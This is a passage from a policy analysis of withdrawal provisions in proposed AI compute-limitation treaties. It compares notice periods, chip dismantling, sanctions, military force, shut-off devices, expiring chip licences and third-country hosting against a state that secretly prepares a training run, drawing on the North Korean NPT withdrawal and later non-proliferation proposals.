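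A longer notice period can help against a less bold cheat. Suppose the run is ten times larger, at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the treaty has no dismantling duty. During the notice period, the state trains secretly on its 100,000 hidden chips but leaves its million declared chips alone because inspectors are watching. When the period ends, it uses all 1.1 million. It finishes 244 days after the announcement with four months' notice, and 465 days after with twelve months' notice.

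In this example, the longer period adds 221 days of warning, almost as much as it does against a state that waits to start training. This gain depends on the hidden stock being too small for the training and on inspectors staying at the declared sites. The inspectors may not be allowed to stay, since North Korea removed them before it announced its exit.

### Better algorithms and more chips

The training times above assume present methods. According to Scher and colleagues, who take the figure from a 2024 study of language models, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. The table shows how long 100,000 chips would need to train a system as capable as one that takes them 146 days today, if the computation needed falls at that rate or at a slower rate that restrictions on research might produce.

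| Years from now | Needs fall by a factor of 3 a year | Needs fall by a factor of 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 days | 97 days |
| 2 | 16 days | 65 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 43 days |

Progress may also come in jumps. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A secret discovery of that size would reduce the 146 days to 20, and the other parties might see no sign of it.

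At the historical rate, it would take less than six years before a developer could match Grok 4 with a run below the 10^24 ceiling. At the slower rate, it would take about fifteen. All three proposals allow the limit to be changed, and Miotti's requires a review at least once a year. A fixed notice period has no such adjustment, even though the training time it has to cover keeps shrinking.

Growth in the number of chips has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading state and a follower. Both stop improving their systems, so the visible gap in ability stays the same. But both keep installing chips, which would let the follower advance faster if it broke the agreement, so the gap is a poor guide to how much time the leader would have to respond.

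If the stock of declared chips grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, roughly the recent growth in sales of AI computing power, the million chips in the example would become 2.5 million after a year and could complete the larger run in 6 days instead of 15. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production so that stockpiling does not shorten the time a state needs after withdrawal. It also requires the council's consensus before members transfer chip-making equipment to each other, partly in case the recipient later withdraws. These provisions probably do more to preserve warning than the extra eight months of notice, because a state cannot evade them by ignoring the withdrawal clause.

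### The duty to dismantle

Inspectors can dismantle only the hardware they know about, so the duty to give up chips would not slow training in a state that relies on undeclared ones. A government with half its training done could even cooperate, spending 73 days handing over its declared chips while its hidden cluster finished the run.

The duty would also seriously harm an honest state that withdraws. The state would lose chips it could have kept by staying in the treaty, and those chips may be running services for hospitals and companies. A country that makes advanced chips would also have to give up factories that other members probably depend on. As with a very long notice period, a government that expects such losses might refuse to join, or might keep some chips undeclared as insurance.

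But a state that surrenders its declared chips is much less dangerous afterwards, even if it has hidden others. In the example, the state is left with 100,000 chips instead of 1.1 million, so the larger run takes 146 days instead of 13. Once training is finished, a state with fewer chips can also run fewer copies of the model. Dismantling could therefore limit what a state can do with a finished model, which no notice period can do by itself.

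The duty may also give the other parties early warning. If the leaving state refuses to shut down its data centres, they learn within days or weeks that it does not intend to comply, and they can cite a specific breach while it is still a member. The NPT did not provide this in North Korea's case, because it did not require the country to give up its spent fuel before leaving.

A refusal to dismantle would be weaker evidence of hidden chips, because an honest state might also refuse, especially if it is leaving in response to a rival's development of advanced AI. Suppose that half of all leaving states have cheated, and that 90 percent of the cheaters refuse to dismantle, compared with 60 percent of the honest states. A refusal then raises the probability of earlier cheating only from 50 to 60 percent. The other parties might still want to react, because a state that keeps a million declared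 chips is dangerous whether or not it has hidden more. However, they might have only about two weeks to do so.

How early the warning comes depends on deadlines, and Article XV sets none before the end of the twelve months. A state could agree to dismantle, then spend months negotiating over transport and storage without ever openly refusing. Scher and colleagues suggest a schedule for a different stage, when members first bring their chips under monitoring. Members would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days.

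A similar schedule could apply to withdrawal. Operators probably couldn't move so much hardware in ten days, but they could switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. The draft already provides for this method when other verification fails. A state with half its training done would then have to comply or openly refuse 63 days before the training finished. If it complied, the other parties would at least know that its largest declared sites were idle.

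Inspectors could also use the notice period to search for undeclared chips, but the later version of the draft makes this difficult in the most important cases. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. If either gave notice of withdrawal, it could apparently veto inspections of its own suspected sites, because Article XV does not suspend its vote. The earlier version requires only a majority of the council's 15 members, which would be harder for one state to block. Both versions normally allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

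### The cost to a party that keeps its word

The reasoning behind Finke's four-month notice period implies that a much longer one could trap a law-abiding party, though Finke does not argue directly against twelve months. Suppose an outsider starts building a data centre for 100,000 chips on the day a signatory gives notice. The outsider finishes construction on day 122 and completes a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on day 268. With four months' notice, the signatory can start training on the same day as the outsider. If the notice period is twelve months, the signatory remains bound for 97 days after the outsider's run ends.

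Under MIRI's draft, the signatory would be in a worse position because it would also have given up its chips by the end of its notice period. The dismantling duty would do more than the length of the notice to prevent it from catching up.

Finke adds that governments are likely to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than in most areas of policy, and so will want a plausible way out of a treaty. If the treaty restricts their sovereignty too much, they become more likely to violate it. In Finke's scenario they would need little provocation, because the signatories cannot disable each other's chips and the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. This concern is reasonable and applies most to a government that joined with doubts about how dangerous AI is.

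Scher and colleagues would not accept catching up as a legitimate reason to leave. They expect superintelligent AI to threaten even the country that builds it, so they think a signatory gains nothing by winning the race. Their draft offers other ways to deal with a country outside the treaty, from export controls and sanctions up to force. If they are right about the danger, a long notice period does the law-abiding party little harm. A government that thinks it could control such a system would probably prefer Finke's terms.

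Being bound for a while may also be less damaging than it seems. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower breaks the agreement at once while the leader waits out a 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 40. That result depends on the model's assumptions about the two countries, and it is no reassurance for a signatory that started behind or had surrendered its chips.

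The parties could also respond to an outsider without any of them withdrawing. Finke treats the end of a compute treaty as a series of increases in the permitted amount of training, and the signatories could raise their own limit if an outsider was about to reach it. The earlier version of the twelve-month draft would let the head of its agency change the training limits immediately when delay would create a security risk, subject to the council's approval within thirty days. This power was probably meant for lowering the limits, but the text does not restrict it to that. A procedure like this would answer much of Finke's concern while keeping a longer notice period for states that wanted to leave for other reasons.

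Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke bases this recommendation on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and on disputed withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is weak support because it had a withdrawal clause and Japan used it.

A capable outsider might also appear after the treaty is signed. Finke suggests a member could then invoke the rule on fundamental change of circumstances. But that rule applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who left out the clause because no such rival existed would struggle to claim they had never considered one.

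## Rules and penalties meant to make withdrawal unrewarding

North Korea kept its reactor, reprocessing plant and spent fuel when it left the NPT, and the Security Council imposed no penalty until North Korea had tested a bomb. Governments and former officials have since proposed rules that would take away what a state gains by leaving. Most of these rules would keep the three-month notice period but change what the state may keep and how quickly others would act against it. Those terms matter more than the notice period when the state has already prepared in secret.

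### Giving back what membership brought

A member of the NPT without nuclear weapons can import reactors, fuel and equipment that suppliers would mostly refuse to sell to a non-member. France proposed in 2004 that a state leaving the treaty should lose the use of these imports and return them. In 2005 the 25 members of the European Union adopted a common approach, quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev, under which the state would freeze imported facilities and materials, then dismantle them or send them back under IAEA control. Japan wanted suppliers to secure a right to the "return or neutralization" of their exports. Neutralization is more realistic for a large reactor, because a used one is hard to ship back.

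The United States presented a longer list of consequences at the NPT review conference on 23 May 2005. *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) summarized and supported its main points. Suppliers would write into their contracts a right to take back what they had supplied, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, could add this right to its guidelines. If a state was leaving to pursue weapons or uninspected nuclear work, its notice of withdrawal alone would justify cutting off supplies. Governments with good intelligence services would watch the state for secret transfers and try to stop them. The Security Council would meet promptly and could order the return of equipment. The American delegate said the other parties' right to consider what a withdrawal meant for their security was as sovereign as the right to leave.

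A rule requiring states that withdraw to return their nuclear imports would have recovered little from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the Yongbyon reactor was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and that its uranium probably came largely from North Korean mines. Soviet help, which included training scientists, began in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Germany proposed in 2004 to restrict know-how as well as equipment to peaceful use, but engineers cannot hand back what they have learned. The rule would do more harm to a state that runs imported power reactors on imported fuel, because leaving could also mean losing electricity.

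### Safeguards that outlast membership

The usual safeguards agreement between the IAEA and a non-nuclear state lapses when the state leaves the NPT. The agency also has an older type of agreement, which covers particular facilities and materials and does not depend on NPT membership. Ford suggests that states should agree in advance that the older type of safeguards will apply if they withdraw, and that suppliers could refuse to trade with any state that does not agree.

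The European Union's common approach would have kept all of a withdrawing state's peaceful nuclear facilities under safeguards permanently, including those the state had built itself. Bunn and Timerbaev support this even for a withdrawal that threatens nobody, arguing that the state acquired the facilities while publicly committed, as a treaty member, to using them peacefully. A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed a similar rule, with increasingly severe Security Council measures against any state that broke it.

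In North Korea's case this rule would have covered the right material, since most of the plutonium for the first arsenal came from fuel that inspectors had counted and sealed. But North Korea expelled the inspectors before it announced its exit. If the agreement had survived the withdrawal, the later reprocessing would have remained illegal but been no harder to carry out. If inspectors can stay, they can report within days that a state has started to divert material, which lets other states respond sooner, but they see only the facilities on their list.

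### Declaring a withdrawal dangerous in advance

Bunn and Timerbaev wanted the Security Council to state, before the next withdrawal, how it would respond to one. Bunn and Rhinelander add that NPT members have in effect consented to the Council's involvement, because Article X requires them to send it their reasons for withdrawing. The Council had made general statements and rules before. In 1992 its members' leaders declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and in 2004 Resolution 1540 addressed the danger of terrorists acquiring them. A UN panel of former leaders also recommended that any notice of withdrawal prompt immediate verification of the state's compliance, on the Council's orders if necessary. Inspectors would then start looking for hidden work during the notice period.

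The most developed plan came from Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea withdrew. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt (2020) accepts that nobody can deny members the right to leave, but looks for ways to dissuade them. As Ford summarises it, the binding resolution Goldschmidt wants the Security Council to adopt would apply equally to every country. It would give the IAEA wider inspection rights in any state that has violated its safeguards agreement. After a withdrawal, it would keep safeguards on sensitive plants, such as those for enrichment, and forbid the state to use previously inspected materials and facilities for weapons. It would also define any withdrawal as a threat to international peace. A narrower version would do so only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation.

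The narrower version is fairer to honest states, but a cheating state could escape it by giving notice of withdrawal before being found in violation. In 1993, North Korea gave its first notice 20 days before the IAEA's Board found it in violation, so the rule would not have applied unless it also counted findings made during the notice period. A state whose secret work nobody had discovered would also escape it.

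Both versions would spare the Council an argument about whether the withdrawal was dangerous, but it would still have to vote on specific penalties, and any permanent member could veto them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty can therefore survive a veto, but a reluctant great power can still decline to enforce it.

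### Two decades without a binding rule

The 2005 review conference ended without agreement on any of these ideas. In 2008 South Korea joined the United States in calling on all countries to end nuclear cooperation with a state that left the treaty. In 2009 the Security Council, in Resolution 1887, "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of their exports and "urged" them to require permanent safeguards. The resolution's withdrawal language was not binding. More than a decade later, Ford called it the only action anyone had taken on these proposals.

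Eleven states kept the subject on the agenda with a working paper, the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), which lists "discouraging withdrawal" among its topics. The United Nations expected the 2026 review conference to consider measures on withdrawal. The conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that an important reason for the failure was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities.

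The review conference could not agree to criticise North Korea, the only state to have left the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several delegations objected when a revised draft omitted a sentence expressing concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The final draft also had no paragraph on the programme, apparently because Russia objected. The next review conference is due in 2031.

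Ford blames Russia and China above all for the lack of progress. This is an American official's view of his opponents, and Russia's position has varied. In 2005 Russia told the review conference that it favoured political measures to make states act more responsibly when deciding whether to withdraw, as long as nobody revised the treaty.

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object for a different reason. They see the NPT as unequal because five states may keep nuclear weapons and have not disarmed, so they do not want to make the treaty harder for everyone else to leave. Ford answers that non-nuclear states benefit greatly when their neighbours also have no nuclear weapons. This is reasonable, but enforcement remains unequal because the five recognised nuclear powers are also the Security Council's permanent members, and each can veto a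 penalty against itself or a friendly state.

Another objection is based on sovereignty, and Ford partly shares it. He thinks it would be unfair to change the terms after states ratified a treaty that gave them a right to withdraw. If American alliances collapsed and Estonia or South Korea faced invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour, he argues, nobody could in good conscience tell that country to stay in the treaty. He also says the International Court of Justice has accepted the use of nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake, but in its 1996 opinion the court said it could not decide the question. Ford expects justified withdrawals to be extremely rare, and he thinks no actual or threatened withdrawal so far has been justified.

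His alternative is for willing governments to act without the Council. Their national laws would impose sanctions on any state that left after violating the treaty. Allies would also declare in advance that a hostile violator's withdrawal threatened them all, which could justify a request for help under NATO's mutual defence clause. These governments could respond within days, and no outsider could veto their response. But they could also decide for themselves whether a violation had occurred, so other countries might dismiss the sanctions as politically motivated.

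### Sanctions, sabotage and force under Article XII

The draft compute treaty by Scher and colleagues also lets governments act without the Security Council. Its Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligent AI in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Members should normally begin with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Council. If these fail, or if there is no time to try them, a member may sabotage the work with a cyber operation, seize the chips, or destroy the data centre by military force. Article XV extends these powers to states that have left the treaty, so a state cannot escape them by withdrawing.

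The declared chips are the easiest to attack because inspectors know where they are. In the earlier example of a state with a million declared H100-equivalents and 100,000 hidden ones, the hidden chips alone would need 146 days for the larger run. The declared chips do as much work in one day as the hidden chips do in ten, so if both run until the declared chips stop on day *t*, the hidden chips finish the run on day 146 − 10*t*. This assumes the state has copied the partly trained model to its hidden site.

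| When the declared chips stop | When the run finishes |
|---|---|
| Never | Day 13 |
| Day 10 | Day 46 |
| Day 7 | Day 76 |
| Day 1 | Day 136 |
| On the day of the announcement | Day 146 |

Sanctions would rarely work within 13 days, so a government that took Article XII seriously would probably have to use the article's emergency exception. Even an immediate and successful attack on the declared sites would leave the hidden cluster working. The attackers would then have 146 days to find it, and after an attack they could hardly expect help from inspectors.

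The evidence could also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. A data centre is harder to judge than a weapons factory, because the same chips can run lawful services. Article XII also allows action against a state that only intends to break the rules. A state might use a weak suspicion as an excuse to destroy an economic rival's computers.

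To guard against misuse, the draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids actions aimed at taking territory or changing a government. The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop. The Executive Council reviews each action and can call for sanctions if the action was unjustified. But the review would come too late to save the data centre or anyone killed in it. If the council needs consensus for this decision, as it does for challenge inspections, the United States and China could each block criticism of their own attacks.

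Article XII also prohibits members from retaliating against a justified action. A government whose data centres have been attacked may not accept that the attack was justified, and a state that has left the treaty may say that the rule no longer applies to it. International law would give that state some support. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and its obligations take precedence over those in other treaties. Scher and colleagues argue that threats from superintelligence could develop so fast that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive, but many governments would reject this interpretation.

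A weaker state might join despite these risks because refusing would not make it safer. Article XII also applies to non-members, while members may own chips under inspection without facing an attack. The United States and China would find the terms easier to accept at first because they would run the Executive Council, but each would also be giving the other a written argument for bombing its data centres.

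### Slow connections, shut-off devices and licences

Engineers could make declared chips less useful for a forbidden training run without attacking them. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. The draft would let inspectors limit these connections so that a data centre could serve customers but not train a large model. A state that withdrew would have to install faster equipment before it could train one. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long this would take, and a state that planned ahead could store the cables and switches nearby, much as the German navy stored its torpedo tubes.

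The draft also mentions remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could no longer verify. Scher and colleagues suggest a stronger version for parties worried about withdrawal. American and Chinese officials would install shut-off devices in each other's declared clusters, and either government could use them to permanently disable the other's chips. If the devices worked immediately, they would delay the run in the example from day 13 to day 146 without a missile strike.

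A state physically controls its own data centres, so it could remove shut-off devices or block their signal before announcing its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that present technology probably has weaknesses that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and shut-off devices could have similar ones. The devices would be most useful if inspectors could detect tampering quickly and the other government then triggered the shut-off without waiting for formal notice of withdrawal.

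Mutual switches could also help a state that cheats. If the leaving state shuts off its rival's declared clusters on the day it withdraws, and the rival does the same in return, the leaver still has 100,000 hidden chips and the rival has none. A criminal or a third government that stole the codes could also shut off either country's declared clusters. If the shut-off were permanent, nobody could reverse it after a false alarm.

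A licence avoids some of these problems. Factories would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would stop working unless several parties regularly renewed its licence. The other parties could stop renewing, without having to send a signal to a hostile data centre. If every licence lasted a week, the declared chips could run for at most seven days after the last renewal, and the run in the example would finish no earlier than day 76. Licences lasting a month might not expire until after the run was complete.

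Licences could also disable some undeclared chips, because a chip stolen after it leaves the factory still contains the lock. They would not affect chips made before the system began, and a state with enough time and skill might break the lock. The parties would need inspectors in every advanced chip factory, including those in the country they are worried about.

These devices are much less violent than an air strike, which might make them easier to accept. But a government that allowed them would need its main rival's permission to keep ordinary computer services running, and the rival could threaten to withhold it in a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. Military and intelligence agencies would probably demand exemptions, and exempt data centres would be the natural place to prepare a forbidden run.

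### Keeping chips in third countries

Scher and colleagues also suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. The host could stop the machines by cutting off their electricity the day the owner announced its withdrawal, and the owner could not remove a lock or expel the inspectors. This would probably control declared chips more reliably than a device inside the owner's territory, but it would not affect chips hidden at home.

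An international data centre could have a mixed staff, as a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands does. Bunn and Timerbaev describe the plant, which Dutch, German and British partners own through a company called Urenco. Employees from all three countries work there, so a Dutch employee would probably notice if German colleagues began making material for a bomb. Bunn and Timerbaev suggested a similar arrangement for Iran in 2005. Urenco is only a partial precedent, though, because its partners were friendly governments with little reason to cheat each other.

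Few neutral countries could host even a modest share of the chips that the United States and China own. A million H100-equivalents need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the two countries own many times that number. A host would also gain a lot of influence over both powers. It might seize the chips, favour one side in a quarrel, or give in to threats from the owner. Poor supervision could also create new hidden stocks, as the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres suggest.

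The U.S. and Chinese governments would probably accept hosting for only a small part of their hardware, because the United States restricts where advanced chips go and China has been trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Smaller countries that already rent computing power from abroad would lose less under such a rule.

### What the measures change

The table compares the measures by their effect on a state that has prepared in secret.

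| Measure | Lengthens the remaining time? | Shortens the response time? | Raises the cost of leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of imports | Only if the state needs them and hands them over | No | Yes, for a state that relies on foreign fuel |
| Continuing safeguards | No | Yes, if inspectors can stay | Slightly |
| Council resolution agreed in advance | No | Partly, because penalties need another vote | Only if penalties follow |
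| Sanctions already in national law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Force under Article XII | Yes, for chips the attacker can find | Yes, because one state may act alone | Yes |
| Slow connections between chips | Yes, by an unknown amount | No | Slightly |
| Shut-off devices | Yes, for declared chips | Yes | Yes |
| Expiring licences | Yes, including some hidden chips | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting in third countries | Yes, for declared chips | Yes, if the host cooperates | Yes |

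Penalties for withdrawal itself give a state that is already cheating a reason to stay in the treaty and finish its work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The other parties would then lose the warning that an open withdrawal gives them. Penalties are less likely to have this effect if they apply equally to forbidden work by members, as those in Article XII do.

Measures that act on declared chips also give a government a reason to hide more of them, even if it has no plan to leave the treaty. Stricter rules on withdrawal therefore need better accounting for chips from the factory onwards.

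### Fixed responses and great powers

A promise to punish deters a state only if that state expects the promise to be kept. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy promised to help France and Belgium immediately if Germany flagrantly broke the rules on the demilitarised Rhineland, once they were satisfied that the situation required immediate action. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, neither guarantor used force. The breach was obvious, but each government could still decide that it did not call for war.

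Article XII leaves even more discretion, because it allows members to act but does not oblige them to. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents for using force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on data centres in the United States or China could lead to nuclear war, and the attacker would have to accept that risk on uncertain evidence about a training run.

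Scher and colleagues think governments would accept it once they understood that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They made Article XII explicit partly so that a state that thinks such a system would be beneficial still expects others to stop it from building one. The argument is coherent, but it works only if the leaving state also believes its rival is frightened enough to risk nuclear war. If it thinks the rival is unsure about the danger, it may expect only protests and sanctions.

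An uncertain rival could more easily respond by resuming its own training. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A threat to resume training is believable because carrying it out requires no attack and keeps the rival from falling behind. Iklé would have called this a restorative measure, but it would also restart the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

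Expiring licences and foreign hosting are more credible against a great power than a threat of force, because the other parties can stop the chips without attacking its territory. The withdrawing state would then have to decide whether to break the locks or use force against the host. But the United States and China are the countries best able to refuse such terms in treaty negotiations. China already makes some AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the world's. Either country could insist on keeping enough unlocked chips at home for a forbidden run.
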